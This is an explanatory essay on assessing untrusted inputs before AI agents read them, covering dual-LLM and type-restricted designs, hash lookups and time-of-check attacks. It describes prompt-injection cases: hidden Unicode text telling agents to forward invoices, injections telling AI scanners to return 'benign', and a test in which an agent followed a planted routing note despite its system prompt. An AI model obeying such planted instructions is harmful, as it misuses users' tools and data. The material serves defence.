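# Assessing How Dangerous an Input Is Before an AI Agent or a Person Reads It

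## Why judge an input before reading it

Assessing an input before reading it can protect AI agents and people from hostile content. A program examines an email, web page, file or other item from outside and briefly reports how dangerous it looks. The agent or person due to read the item sees only the report until they decide what to do with the item. Spam filters and malware scanners use a similar idea. Language models have given it a further use, because a program built on one can start doing damage simply by reading something.

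The *input* is a piece of outside content. The *assessor* is the program, model or service that examines the input for the *reader*, the agent or person who may see it later. The assessor first gives the reader a *verdict*, which can be a yes or no, a score or a category. *Exposure* is the moment the input enters an agent's context or a person's view.

### How an agent reads

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, send a message, run code or pay a bill. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of running one, the agent loop. Software gives the model the developer's standing instructions, the user's task and a list of tools. The model returns either an answer, which ends the loop, or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it returns a request, the software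 makes the call, appends the result to the conversation history and queries the model again with the whole history. That history is the agent's *context*, the only input the model receives at each step. When a user wants an email summarised, the email's text enters the context as a tool result, shortly after the user's request.

Each message in the history has a role, such as system, user or tool, but the loop turns the list into a single string before the model processes it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of injection detectors, traces the weakness to this step, where text from trusted and untrusted sources becomes one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model works with) and passes through the same layers. Nothing in the architecture stops the model from following a line in an email as an instruction.

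*Prompt injection* exploits this with text in an input that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The name recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is misleading. Developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the form's contents so that the database can never interpret the contents as a command. Developers can't enforce that separation in a language model, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview.

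Developers do mark the boundary in softer ways, with delimiters, role labels, warnings and training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls the first three useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. A warning failed in a test by the security company Reco. The system prompt told Claude Fable 5 to treat the text of customer records as passive data and never follow instructions found there. A fake "routing note" in one record told the agent to look up an unrelated company's deals, and the agent ran the query.

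*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attempted 272,000 such attacks on 13 frontier models. About 3% succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models do better. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the firm behind the competition.

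Those numbers are low, and an agent's owner might reasonably accept them for many jobs. They are harder to accept for a mailbox, where a message costs almost nothing to send and an attacker can reword it and try again. Even if no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be around 2%, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of attacks. Five security experts interviewed in October for *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (Boero, 2026) still held that the best models could not fend off the attack, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large public bounty on it in November, co-sponsored by frontier labs. Reading an input therefore carries a risk that varies by model, and assessing the input first lets the reader decide whether to take that risk.

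### From arrival to decision

Choosing whether to read an input requires something to hold its content back. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Willison (2023) used a controller for this, an ordinary program with no language model in it. When an email arrives, the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1, and only the name enters the agent's context. The name is an *opaque variable*, which the agent can pass on without seeing what it stands for. Costa and colleagues write this step as an algorithm. For each tool result *v*, the software creates a fresh name *x*, records in its own memory that *x* stands for *v*, and puts *x* into the history in place of *v*. If the model later requests a tool call with *x* as an argument, the software swaps *v* back in just before making the call.

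The agent next requests an assessment of $VAR1. The controller passes the stored content to the assessor and returns the verdict. Some assessors look only at where the input came from, some open it in an isolated environment, and some are quarantined models, which read the text but have no tools and can only return answers. A quarantined model's verdict has to be short because a free-text explanation could carry the injection to the agent. Willison therefore bars a quarantined model's unfiltered output from reaching the agent, except in tasks such as sorting text into a fixed set of categories, where ordinary code can confirm that the output is one of them.

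With the verdict in hand, the reader has four options:

- **Open the input.** The controller places the content in the agent's context, or on the person's screen, and exposure happens as it would have without an assessor.
- **Open it with fewer permissions.** The agent gives up some of its tools first. David C commends a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. An agent reading a stranger's email would then be able to do only what its owner would let the stranger do.
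- **Pass it on unread.** The agent sends $VAR1 to another tool or to a person without opening it.
- **Discard it.**

An agent can complete more tasks than one might expect by passing data on unread, but not all of them. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would solve it whatever the data is. Moving every new invoice to one folder is such a task, but paying each invoice the right amount is not, because the next step depends on what the invoice contains. A verdict on the input makes some of the remaining tasks possible, because it lets the agent choose among a few courses of action according to the content without the content entering its context.

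### Four harms, and who suffers them

An input can take over an agent. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails carried fake invoices for about $88,000, posed as messages from the target's founders or chief executive, and usually went to financial controllers. Their HTML also contained a line of white one-pixel text in Unicode Tag characters, which correspond one-to-one to ordinary letters but are not displayed by mail programs. The decoded line was an instruction to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to an accounts-payable address at the target's own domain.

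Malicious code is an older danger. Madison College's *You have Service Invoice* preserves a 2020 email with an Excel attachment containing macros (small programs inside a document) that downloaded and ran malware. The macros were on a hidden sheet, and the only visible sheet gave instructions for enabling them.

An email can deceive its reader without hidden text or code. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails from a campaign that impersonated chief executives and pressed accounts-payable staff to pay nearly $50,000. The emails placed a fabricated invoice from the software company ServiceNow below the executive's "approval", and an invented exchange between the two firms' leaders below that. An AI agent can believe such a story as readily as a clerk can. Passing a check for one harm also does not rule out another. *A PDF Invoice Contained Bank Details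 for a Money-Mule Account*, by the security vendor IRONSCALES, points out that a clean malware scan of a PDF does not show whether the bank details printed in it are genuine.

The fourth harm is distress, which affects human readers. A threat or a photograph of an injury distresses them as soon as they see it, and later safeguards cannot undo that.

How dangerous an input is therefore depends on its reader as well as the input itself. The Excel file is dangerous to someone whose copy of Excel runs macros, but it has no effect on an agent that receives only the text of the visible sheet. A person can't see the line written in Tag characters, and its effect on agents varies by model. In Sublime's tests, some models never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email.

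What the reader can do next matters at least as much. Google's *Focus on Agents* treats the severity of a rogue action as proportional to the agent's capabilities, and David C advises designers to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The October email might only garble the summary if the agent can do nothing but draft one, but it becomes a working attack if the agent can also forward messages. An assessor therefore ought to know who will read the input and with what permissions, because a risk score that ignores these is incomplete.

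### Three neighbouring ideas

The simplest alternative is to ask the agent whether a text was safe after it has read it, but by then the attacker's text may be influencing the answer. In the public competition, participants had to get the harmful action carried out and also leave no clue in the agent's final response. Sublime's tests showed that some models do spot injections, so asking has some value, but it can't prevent anything the agent has already done. An assessor that is itself a language model also has to read the text, but it has no tools to misuse and can give only a narrow set of answers.

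Filtering the agent's outputs also leaves it exposed to attack. Costa and colleagues class input and output filters as probabilistic defences, which may catch an attack but guarantee nothing. The October campaign suggests why an output filter might miss one, since forwarding an invoice to accounts payable is routine work for a finance agent. Asking a person to approve every action leads to what Willison calls dialog fatigue, in which users learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

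Fixed limits on what can leave the system are more reliable. Willison would allow links only to approved sites and control image addresses just as tightly, since displaying an image can send data to the server that hosts it. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that applies the same approach to a whole product, restricting browsing to cached pages and switching off features such as Agent Mode. Willison (2026) welcomed it because its mechanisms do not depend on an AI judge that an attack could subvert. Such limits work well alongside a verdict and matter most when the verdict is wrong.

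The "Elevated Risk" labels that OpenAI introduced with Lockdown Mode apply to product features rather than individual inputs. A developer who gives OpenAI's coding agent Codex internet access sees the label on the settings screen, and it stays the same whichever page Codex fetches. The label helps the developer decide whether to grant access, but not judge which pages are dangerous.

### The invoice example and its threat model

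Accounts payable is a good running example because a single attachment there can cause all four harms. Agents already do part of this work. Sanooei's documentation for the email platform Nylas describes one that watches an inbox, downloads each invoice, extracts the vendor, invoice number, amount and due date, and forwards a summary to accounting. Suppose a company's agent does this and can also look up suppliers, forward messages and queue payments.

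When an invoice arrives by email, the controller stores it as $VAR1. The assessor examines it and returns a risk level from 1 (no sign of danger) to 5 (almost certainly hostile) and one of eight categories: nothing found, instructions aimed at an agent, malicious code, payment fraud, credential theft, distressing content, bulk mail, or could not assess. At level 1 or 2, the agent opens the invoice normally. At level 3, it first gives up its forwarding and payment tools, and can then only extract the figures for a clerk to check. At level 4, it sends the invoice unread to the security team, and at level 5 it discards the invoice.

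The destination at level 4 should be chosen carefully. In the October campaign, the attacker wanted the email forwarded unchanged to accounts payable. An agent that routinely sent doubtful invoices there would have done what the attacker wanted without reading the hidden instruction.

The attacker in this example is anyone who can get an email into the inbox. They write the whole input, including the sender's display name, the visible text, the hidden HTML, the attachment and any "forwarded" conversation. An email from a genuine supplier's address could also be an attack, since a criminal may have taken over the account. As in the threat model of *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), the attacker works remotely and cannot edit the agent's system prompt or the user's requests. A prudent defender assumes that the attacker knows how the design works, including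 the forty verdicts, and can send as many invoices as they like.

Attackers do not see the verdict. Costa and colleagues likewise assume that an adversary cannot watch the model's queries and responses directly but can observe the effects of certain tool calls. Here, an attacker can observe a reply, a payment, or a request to their web server when something loads a linked image, and can also notice when none of these happens.

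The company's instructions, the tool descriptions, the supplier records and the controller all count as trusted. So do the models, in the sense that nobody has tampered with them. The user's messages are trusted too, but Willison points out that when a clerk copies text from an invoice into the chat, that text bypasses the controller.

The assessor is a difficult case because it has to process the attacker's text, even though the company chose it and the attacker does not run it. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that contained hidden instructions for any "LLM" to classify the email as "benign". By June 2026, attempts to get a benign verdict from AI security tools made up almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing in real email, according to Scholten and Filar (2026) in *Adversarial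 prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*. The controller can check that a verdict is one of the forty it allows, but it can't check whether the verdict is right.

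## Judging an input by its origin and fingerprint

An assessor can judge an input without interpreting its content, by checking where it came from or by computing a short fingerprint of it and looking for that fingerprint on a list of known bad items. Spam filters and browsers have done both for years. The checks take little computation, and prompt injection has no effect on them, because a program that only compares fingerprints can't follow an instruction.

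### Who sent it

Anyone can type any address into the "From" line of an email. Two older standards let the receiving server test part of a message's origin. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending domain attaches a digital signature, which shows that the holder of a particular key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. Neither standard checks the From line, so an attacker can pass both with their own domain while displaying a supplier's address. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) describes a third standard, under which a message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The owner of the From domain can require an exact match or accept any domain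 under the same organisation.

A DMARC pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name but, as Herr and Levine state explicitly, not that the message is safe. DMARC does not analyse content, and it does not address lookalike domains or false display names. It also authenticates domains rather than people, so a supplier's bookkeeper and a thief using the bookkeeper's account get the same result. A failure isn't conclusive either, because some authorised messages fail, for instance after a mailing list has altered them.

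A pass does give the receiver a reliable name to which it can attach a reputation. Reputation is a record of how a domain's earlier messages or pages turned out. It is useful against senders who misbehave repeatedly, but it is little help with a domain registered yesterday. It is also less useful on the web, where many people can write on the same site. A hostile comment under a product page appears at a respectable address, and blocking the whole domain would block every harmless page on it. Information flow control, which often assigns trust labels by origin, has the same problem.

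Some commercial assessors for agents first check where an input came from. Superagent's *Context Guardrails* scores web pages, emails and software packages on who published them, how they behave and what they contain. By default, a new lookup immediately returns a preliminary score based on identity alone, while a deeper scan finishes in the background. An agent that acted on the preliminary score would judge the hostile comment by the site it was posted on.

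### Matching a fingerprint

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a fixed-length fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single byte produces a completely different hash. If an input's hash is on a list of known malware hashes, this therefore shows, for practical purposes, that the input is identical to a file an analyst has already judged.

The lack of a match is very weak evidence that a file is safe. An attacker can change a PDF's hash by adding a space, and an invoice made out to a particular company is probably a new file anyway. Lists of dangerous web addresses can also miss new sites. According to Google (2024), most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes, while Chrome used to update its local list every 30 to 60 minutes. Google removed the wait for an update by moving the check to a list on its own servers, but the standard check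 still catches only sites that Google has already confirmed to be unsafe.

### A private lookup, step by step

Consulting someone else's list normally tells its owner what the reader is about to open. Google's Safe Browsing service, which Chrome, Firefox and Safari use, offers developers a simple lookup that works this way. If an invoice links to https://billing.supplier.example/inv/204.html, the client sends that full address and gets an answer. The service also offers a lookup that sends only fragments of hashes, which Google's *Real Time Mode* describes.

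1. The client breaks the address into the expressions that a list might contain. There are six here, including billing.supplier.example/inv/204.html, billing.supplier.example/inv/ and supplier.example/.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of each expression.
3. It looks for those hashes in a downloaded cache of likely-benign sites. If it finds one, it checks only a local list of threats, and contacts Google only if something on that list matches.
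4. Otherwise, it cuts each hash down to its first four bytes. It answers what it can from recent results stored on the device.
5. It sends the remaining four-byte prefixes to Google.
6. Google returns the full hash of every listed item that begins with one of those prefixes, along with the type of threat and an expiry time.
7. The client compares the returned hashes with its own. A match means "unsafe" and no match means "safe". If the request fails, the result is "unsure" and the client falls back on its local list.

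Google receives only hash prefixes, never the address or a complete hash. How well this hides the page depends on how many addresses share a prefix, and there are about 4.3 billion possible prefixes. *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing* (Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux, 2015) estimated that up to 14,757 of the 60 trillion web addresses known in 2013 would share a single prefix. For that year's 271 million domain names, the estimated maximum was three, and simple division suggests that most domains would share their prefix with no other domain. Google can't tell whether a single prefix stands for a page or a domain, which helps hide the page. But one page can produce several prefixes, and an unrelated address has only a 1 in 2^64 chance of producing the same two.

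Successive lookups can also reveal what a person is doing. In an example from Trail of Bits' *How safe browsing fails to protect user privacy* (2019), a client sends the prefix for Amazon's home page and then the one for its shopping cart, so Google can be fairly sure that the person is shopping on Amazon. In the older design that both analyses examined, a client sent a prefix only when it matched the local threat list. Educated Guesswork's *Can we make Safe Browsing safer?* gives the match rate as about one hash in 1,400. The real-time version sends prefixes for any address whose safety it can't determine from stored data, so the server receives far more of them.

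Chrome compensates by hiding the user's identity from Google. It encrypts the prefixes so that only Google can read them and sends them to a relay run by a separate company, Fastly. The relay removes the IP address and other identifiers, then forwards the encrypted request to Google among those of many other users.

Google still learns which prefixes somebody checked and when, and it could probably guess the site's address if the site is well known. Google says it can't link one user's checks together. Educated Guesswork is more cautious, because related requests may arrive close together and the privacy protection fails if the relay and the server collude. The relay is also optional for developers who call the service directly, and a company whose agent skipped it would send Google its IP address along with the prefixes.

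The service could improve privacy by sending clients a list of longer hashes, so that they never had to query the server, but the list would take up more space and clients would not get new entries until the next update. Private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique, lets a client query a database without revealing to the server which entry it is looking up. Educated Guesswork cites Checklist, a research system built for Safe Browsing lookups, which eliminated the leak but multiplied communication by 3.3 and server computation by 9.8.

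Loading a page before its safety check finishes is a browser practice that would be dangerous for agents. Firefox begins to fetch a page while the check is still running, and Google has been working on letting Chrome load pages during the check. A person usually has to act on a phishing page before it harms them, so a slightly late warning can still work. An agent may be harmed as soon as the text enters its context. The controller can fetch the page early, but it must withhold the content from the agent until the check is complete.

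### When the list is secret too

Unlike Safe Browsing, screening orders for synthetic DNA requires hiding the list from the client, because a list of dangerous sequences could help someone build a pathogen. Customers' orders may also be trade secrets. SecureDNA is a free screening system designed to protect both the list and the orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes it and reports its performance on 67 million base pairs that providers in the United States, Europe and China had synthesised.

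Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, worked out the protocol partly from its source code. The DNA maker's computer disguises the sequence *s* and sends it to several keyservers, each holding one share of a secret key *k*. The keyservers apply their shares to the disguised sequence, and the computer combines their replies and removes the disguise to get M(*s*)^*k*, where M is a hash function. In the usual form of this technique, the computer sends M(*s*)^*r* for a random number *r*, receives M(*s*)^(*rk*), and cancels the *r*. The computer then sends M(*s*)^*k* to a database that stores the hazards in the same keyed form, and the database replies whether it has a match. This process hides the order from the keyservers and the database, and also keeps the DNA maker from seeing the list of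 hazards.

The key is necessary because the sequences are short. SecureDNA screens orders of 30 base pairs or more, and 30 bases allow about 10^18 combinations. Someone who obtained a database of ordinary hashes could test guesses against it for as long as they liked. With keyed hashes, every guess has to go through the keyservers, which can limit the number of queries. Sherman and colleagues found that a corrupt keyserver could get round the limit by posing as an honest DNA maker and using up that maker's allowance. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixes the authentication flaw that made this possible.

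A company could have its email attachments screened in much the same way, without exposing them by uploading them to a public scanning service. The screening would still find only exact matches. SecureDNA partly addresses this by including mutated versions of each hazard, although there are too many to include them all. An attacker has even more freedom to reword a prompt injection than to mutate a hazardous DNA sequence.

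### The gap between checking and reading

SecureDNA's basic protocol did not tie the database's answer to the query. Sherman and colleagues showed that if a DNA maker reconnected within the same encrypted session, an attacker could swap the answers to two orders. The attack was hypothetical because the software does not allow such reconnections. Version 1.1.0 nonetheless adds an optional mode in which the database returns a signed hash covering both the query and the answer.

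A verdict on a web address has a similar weakness, and here the attack is practical. Whoever controls the site can change what the address leads to, so a page can be harmless when the assessor checks it and malicious when the agent opens it ten seconds later. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. In the classic case, a program checks that a file is safe to open, an attacker replaces the file, and the program opens the replacement under the same name.

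In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) carried out the first study of the problem in agents built on language models. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office environments, and judged by hand whether a later tool call relied on something that an earlier call had read. They found a possible vulnerability in 56 of the tasks, though this figure does not count successful attacks. Rewriting the users' requests to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Combining pairs of tool calls into single operations was more effective and cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

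*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that actually changed, using nine purpose-built cases and five real websites. In one case, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. In others, a pop-up covered the button the agent was about to click, or a one-time password expired. Three agents that selected page elements directly, rather than clicking at screen coordinates, resisted the layout changes. All ten failed when prices or other data changed and when something expired.

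The team then tried two defences on OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed every case. Telling the agent to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. The other defence monitored the page while the agent was planning and cancelled the action if anything changed. With it, none of the 14 attack cases succeeded in ten runs each. It added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the action, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. An attacker would struggle to time a change to so short a gap, but ordinary sites that keep refreshing their advertisements could trigger many false alarms.

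A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on this problem, so the evidence is still limited. But the cause seems unlikely to disappear as models improve. Jiang and colleagues trace the problem to the time a model spends reasoning while the page keeps changing, and a more careful model may well take longer.

An agent that only needs to read a page is easier to protect than one that has to click on a live page. Jiang and colleagues describe the standard remedy in operating systems, which is to hold on to the object itself instead of relying on a name that can change. The controller can do this by fetching the input once, storing the bytes as $VAR1 and computing their hash. The assessor examines those bytes and returns its verdict with the hash. When the agent opens $VAR1, the controller confirms that the hash still matches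 and delivers the stored copy. If the agent wants a newer version of the page, the controller stores it under a new name and requests a new verdict. Delivering the stored copy also stops a site from showing the assessor one page and the reader another.

The stored copy has to include everything the reader will see. An email may load its images from a server when someone opens it, and the sender can change those images after the check, so the controller should save them with the email or remove them. It should treat any linked page as a separate input. Converting a PDF to text can also reveal hidden words, so the assessor should examine the converted text that the agent will receive. Even then, a verdict can go out of date if an analyst later identifies the file as malware, so the expiry times in Safe Browsing's answers are a sensible precaution.

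### An invoice from a hijacked mailbox

Suppose a criminal takes over a genuine supplier's mailbox and replies to an old conversation with a new invoice. The invoice looks like all the others except for the bank details, and the PDF contains a hidden instruction for any agent to approve the payment.

The email passes DMARC because it is sent through the supplier's own mail server. The supplier's domain has a clean record going back years. The PDF is new, so its hash isn't on any list, and the email contains no links to check. An assessor that relied on these tests would return level 1, "nothing found", and the agent would open the invoice with its forwarding and payment tools still available. Tying the verdict to the exact bytes would only ensure that the agent received the same hostile PDF the assessor had approved.

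Counting the supplier's good reputation as evidence of safety makes the assessment worse, since the same invoice from a stranger might have reached level 3. It would be safer to let a bad origin raise the risk level without letting a good one lower it. The company could also restrict the payment tool to the bank account in its own supplier records, and have a clerk phone the supplier before changing those details. That would keep the money out of the criminal's account even if the verdict was wrong, but it would not stop the hidden line from causing the agent to misuse its other tools.

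The assessor could instead return level 3, "could not assess", whenever it has checked only the origin and the fingerprint. The agent would then open the PDF with fewer tools available, and a clerk would check the figures. But a genuine invoice from the same supplier produces the same results in every test, so a clerk would also have to check all the supplier's genuine invoices. To tell the two apart, the assessor would have to examine what the invoice contains.

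## An isolated model that reads and returns a restricted answer

A language model that reads the invoice from the hijacked mailbox might notice both the new bank details and the hidden instruction, but it might also obey the instruction. One family of designs limits the damage by using a reading model that can do almost nothing if an attacker takes it over, and by restricting what that model can pass on.

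### Two models and a controller

In Willison's Dual LLM pattern, the controller carries data between two language models. A *privileged model* takes the user's requests, plans the work and has the tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and Willison assumes it could go rogue at any moment. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email, which the controller has stored as $VAR1:

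1. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt and sends it to the quarantined model.
2. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
3. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

Willison treats the summary as contaminated too, even after further models have processed it.

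Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analysed agents of this kind with Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs. In Dongol's analysis, an injection can't add a tool call, because the only model that reads it has no tools. But it can make an answer wrong, and the agent's plan then uses that answer. In one example, the agent gives the quarantined model its user's private notes along with an attacker's email, asks for a reply to the email, and sends that reply to the attacker. The injection makes the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, so they leak even though the agent has done only what it planned. A company can avoid this particular leak by giving its assessor the invoice and a description of the reader's permissions, but no confidential records.

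Willison called the pattern "pretty bad" in the post that proposed it. It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would waste the whole effort.

The pattern also can't handle tasks whose next step depends on the hidden content. If a quarantined model extracts the total from an invoice, an agent can pay it without seeing the amount, but it can't decide that the invoice looks unusual and needs a manager's attention. An agent arranging a meeting can keep proposing times but can't find out when the other person is free. An agent asked to fix a bug would have to guess what the bug report said.

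### Answers too narrow for an instruction

Willison's exception for fixed categories suggests a way round this. If the agent learns that the other person proposed Friday at 15:00, it can choose its next step, and a time slot cannot contain a command. *Type-directed privilege separation*, introduced in 2025, turns the exception into a general method. The quarantined model converts untrusted text into values of a few permitted types, and only those values reach the privileged model. A value can be an integer, a float (a number with a decimal part), a boolean (true or false) or an enum (one choice from a list fixed in advance). A designer can also combine values into objects with named fields or into arrays (lists).

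Arrays need a maximum length, because a hijacked model could otherwise spell out a sentence with one number per letter. A single integer of unlimited size could also hide a message. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a minimum and a maximum for every number the quarantined model returns.

The permitted types exclude free text because a string long enough to be useful is usually long enough to hold an instruction. If strings could pass, someone would have to decide which ones were attacks, which the design is meant to avoid. Checking that an answer is a whole number between 1 and 5 takes one line of code and no judgement.

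Software has to enforce the format, since a hijacked model may ignore a request to reply with a number. One method is constrained decoding, which AI providers often offer as "structured output". Before the model chooses each token, the software removes every option that would break the required format. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between a user's requests, uses the model provider's interface to hold each reply from the quarantined model to a format set for that step. The model's prompt also forbids commentary and, if the format includes an explicit failure value, tells the model to return it when it can't complete the task.

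Nikolić and colleagues check the answer after the model has written it. Their quarantined model writes one to three sentences of reasoning, then a line with its answer. The software discards the reasoning, so the agent never sees it, and passes on the answer only if it fits the declared type. Writing the reasoning first probably makes the answer more accurate.

### Three agents built this way

The researchers behind type-directed privilege separation tested it on three agents, with a different set of permitted answers for each.

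The shopping agent had to find and buy a product matching a user's description in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. A quarantined model read the reviews and gave each one a support score and a relevance score. The relevance score ran from 0 to 10 and reflected whether the review was coherent and about the right product. The privileged agent saw the median of each score and the number of reviews. The attack added a fake safety alert to one review of the right product, claiming that the product was a banned substance and telling the agent to leave the page.

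The scheduling agent had access to its user's calendar and exchanged emails with another person until they agreed on a time. The quarantined model turned the other person's emails into an array of proposed times, each chosen from a fixed list of slots. It also wrote a description of the meeting, which the privileged agent could copy into the calendar as a variable but couldn't read. A separate model wrote the outgoing emails using the times the privileged agent chose. The attacker, posing as the other person, asked for the user's calendar for the whole week, including the description of every event.

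The bug-fixing agent was the most elaborate. It worked on real problems reported to open-source projects, from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. A quarantined agent read the bug report, explored a copy of the code, and returned a category from a list of about fifty, an estimate of the size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places. It gave each place as a file number, a first line, a last line and a role, such as "suspected to contain the bug". Ordinary software then converted the file numbers back into file names.

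A planner that had never seen the bug report used this information and a clean copy of the code to write three plans in plain English. A quarantined judge, which had seen the report, compared the plans and returned only the number of the best one. The privileged agent then carried out that plan. The agent could safely read the plan's free text because the planner had written it without seeing the attacker's words. The attack was a one-line request in the bug report for an unrelated extra file.

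| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce the first two agents' performance. The differences in their favour were three shopping tasks out of 500 and one email thread out of 100, too few to count as improvements. WebShop is also hard enough that GPT-4o, the model used in both tests, failed most of the shopping tasks with or without the defence.

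The bug-fixing agent, which used the newer GPT-5.2, solved 81 of 180 problems with the defence and 123 without it. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of the written explanations in bug reports, which are very important for repair. A report typically describes what the program does, what it should do instead, and how to reproduce the fault. The privileged agent might learn that lines 40 to 62 of a file probably contain "incorrect conditional logic", but the correct logic may appear only in the report. Line numbers can't convey how software should behave, whereas a score can convey a reviewer's opinion and a list of slots can convey a colleague's availability. Designing even this limited set of answers took considerable testing.

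Assessing danger looks more like the first two tasks. The reader mainly needs to know what to do with the input, and a short list of options can cover that.

The zeros in the table follow from the design, because no sentence from the input reaches the privileged agent. An attacker can still try to make the isolated model return a false but well-formed answer, such as a low score for a good product.

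### Who writes the questions

The simplest restricted answer is a yes or no. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) applies it to an agent that gathers the month's invoices from a set of files and emails them to the accounting department. A separate isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so one hostile file can't affect how the others are treated. At worst, the hostile file is marked as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by sending a real one.

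A yes-or-no answer may be all an attacker needs. The hidden text in the October campaign was meant to get a fake invoice forwarded to accounts payable, and an accurate "yes, this is an invoice" would have helped. The yes-or-no design stops the file from taking over the agent, but someone still has to check whether the invoice is genuine.

An agent can also write its own questions. *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern* (Iskhakov, 2025) describes a commercial version modelled on the board game Guess Who?, in which players identify a hidden character by asking yes-or-no questions. The main agent writes a multiple-choice question about the hidden text, and the quarantined model returns the number of an answer. After several rounds, the agent decides what to do, or asks a person if the method fails.

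Iskhakov's example is a software issue with a hidden comment telling the agent to publish every password and key it can find. The agent asked four questions and learned that the issue contained a non-urgent request to change some documentation and mentioned specific files. The hidden command never reached the agent, but the agent didn't learn about the attack either, because it never asked whether the text contained instructions for an AI. This is acceptable if the agent will never open the issue, but an assessor whose verdict may lead an agent or a person to read the text has to ask about danger every time.

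Nikolić and colleagues built a more flexible version for agents that use websites. Their software covers comments, reviews and other untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders. The agent picks a placeholder, asks any question about the hidden content, and chooses the type of answer, which can also be a date. They tested three agents on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites. The agents completed about as many tasks as when they could see the whole page, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

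The agents gave up on four of 41 kinds of task in GitLab, a real system for managing software projects. All four needed free text, such as a contributor's name or email address. When the quarantined model could return text that the user had approved, the agents did as well as undefended ones. How safe this option is depends on how well the user judges each piece of text.

The team also planted attacks in GitLab issues, which succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent and never against the masked version. When the team deliberately marked one hostile element as trusted, the success rate was 6%, so the protection depends on masking the right parts of the page. The test had only 12 attacker goals, so the gap between 17% and 6% is uncertain.

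With open-ended questioning, an agent could reassemble the attacker's text in its own context by asking for the first letter of a hidden name, then the second, and so on. Nikolić and colleagues tell the agent not to do this, and they use software to limit it to five questions about each element and ten options per multiple-choice question.

The source of the options also matters, because a quarantined model that chose from a list of phrases found in an email would still return the attacker's text. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents built on small models, has a model pick an identifier from a set of candidates, or answer "none" or "ask". The model never writes the value itself. An injection can't redirect a message to a recipient the user didn't state, but it can still affect the message's wording, which CapLite leaves unconstrained.

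A fixed set of questions seems the better choice for assessing invoices. A person can review the questions once, the same questions apply to every invoice, and an agent can't leave out the one about hidden instructions.

### The invoice as a schema

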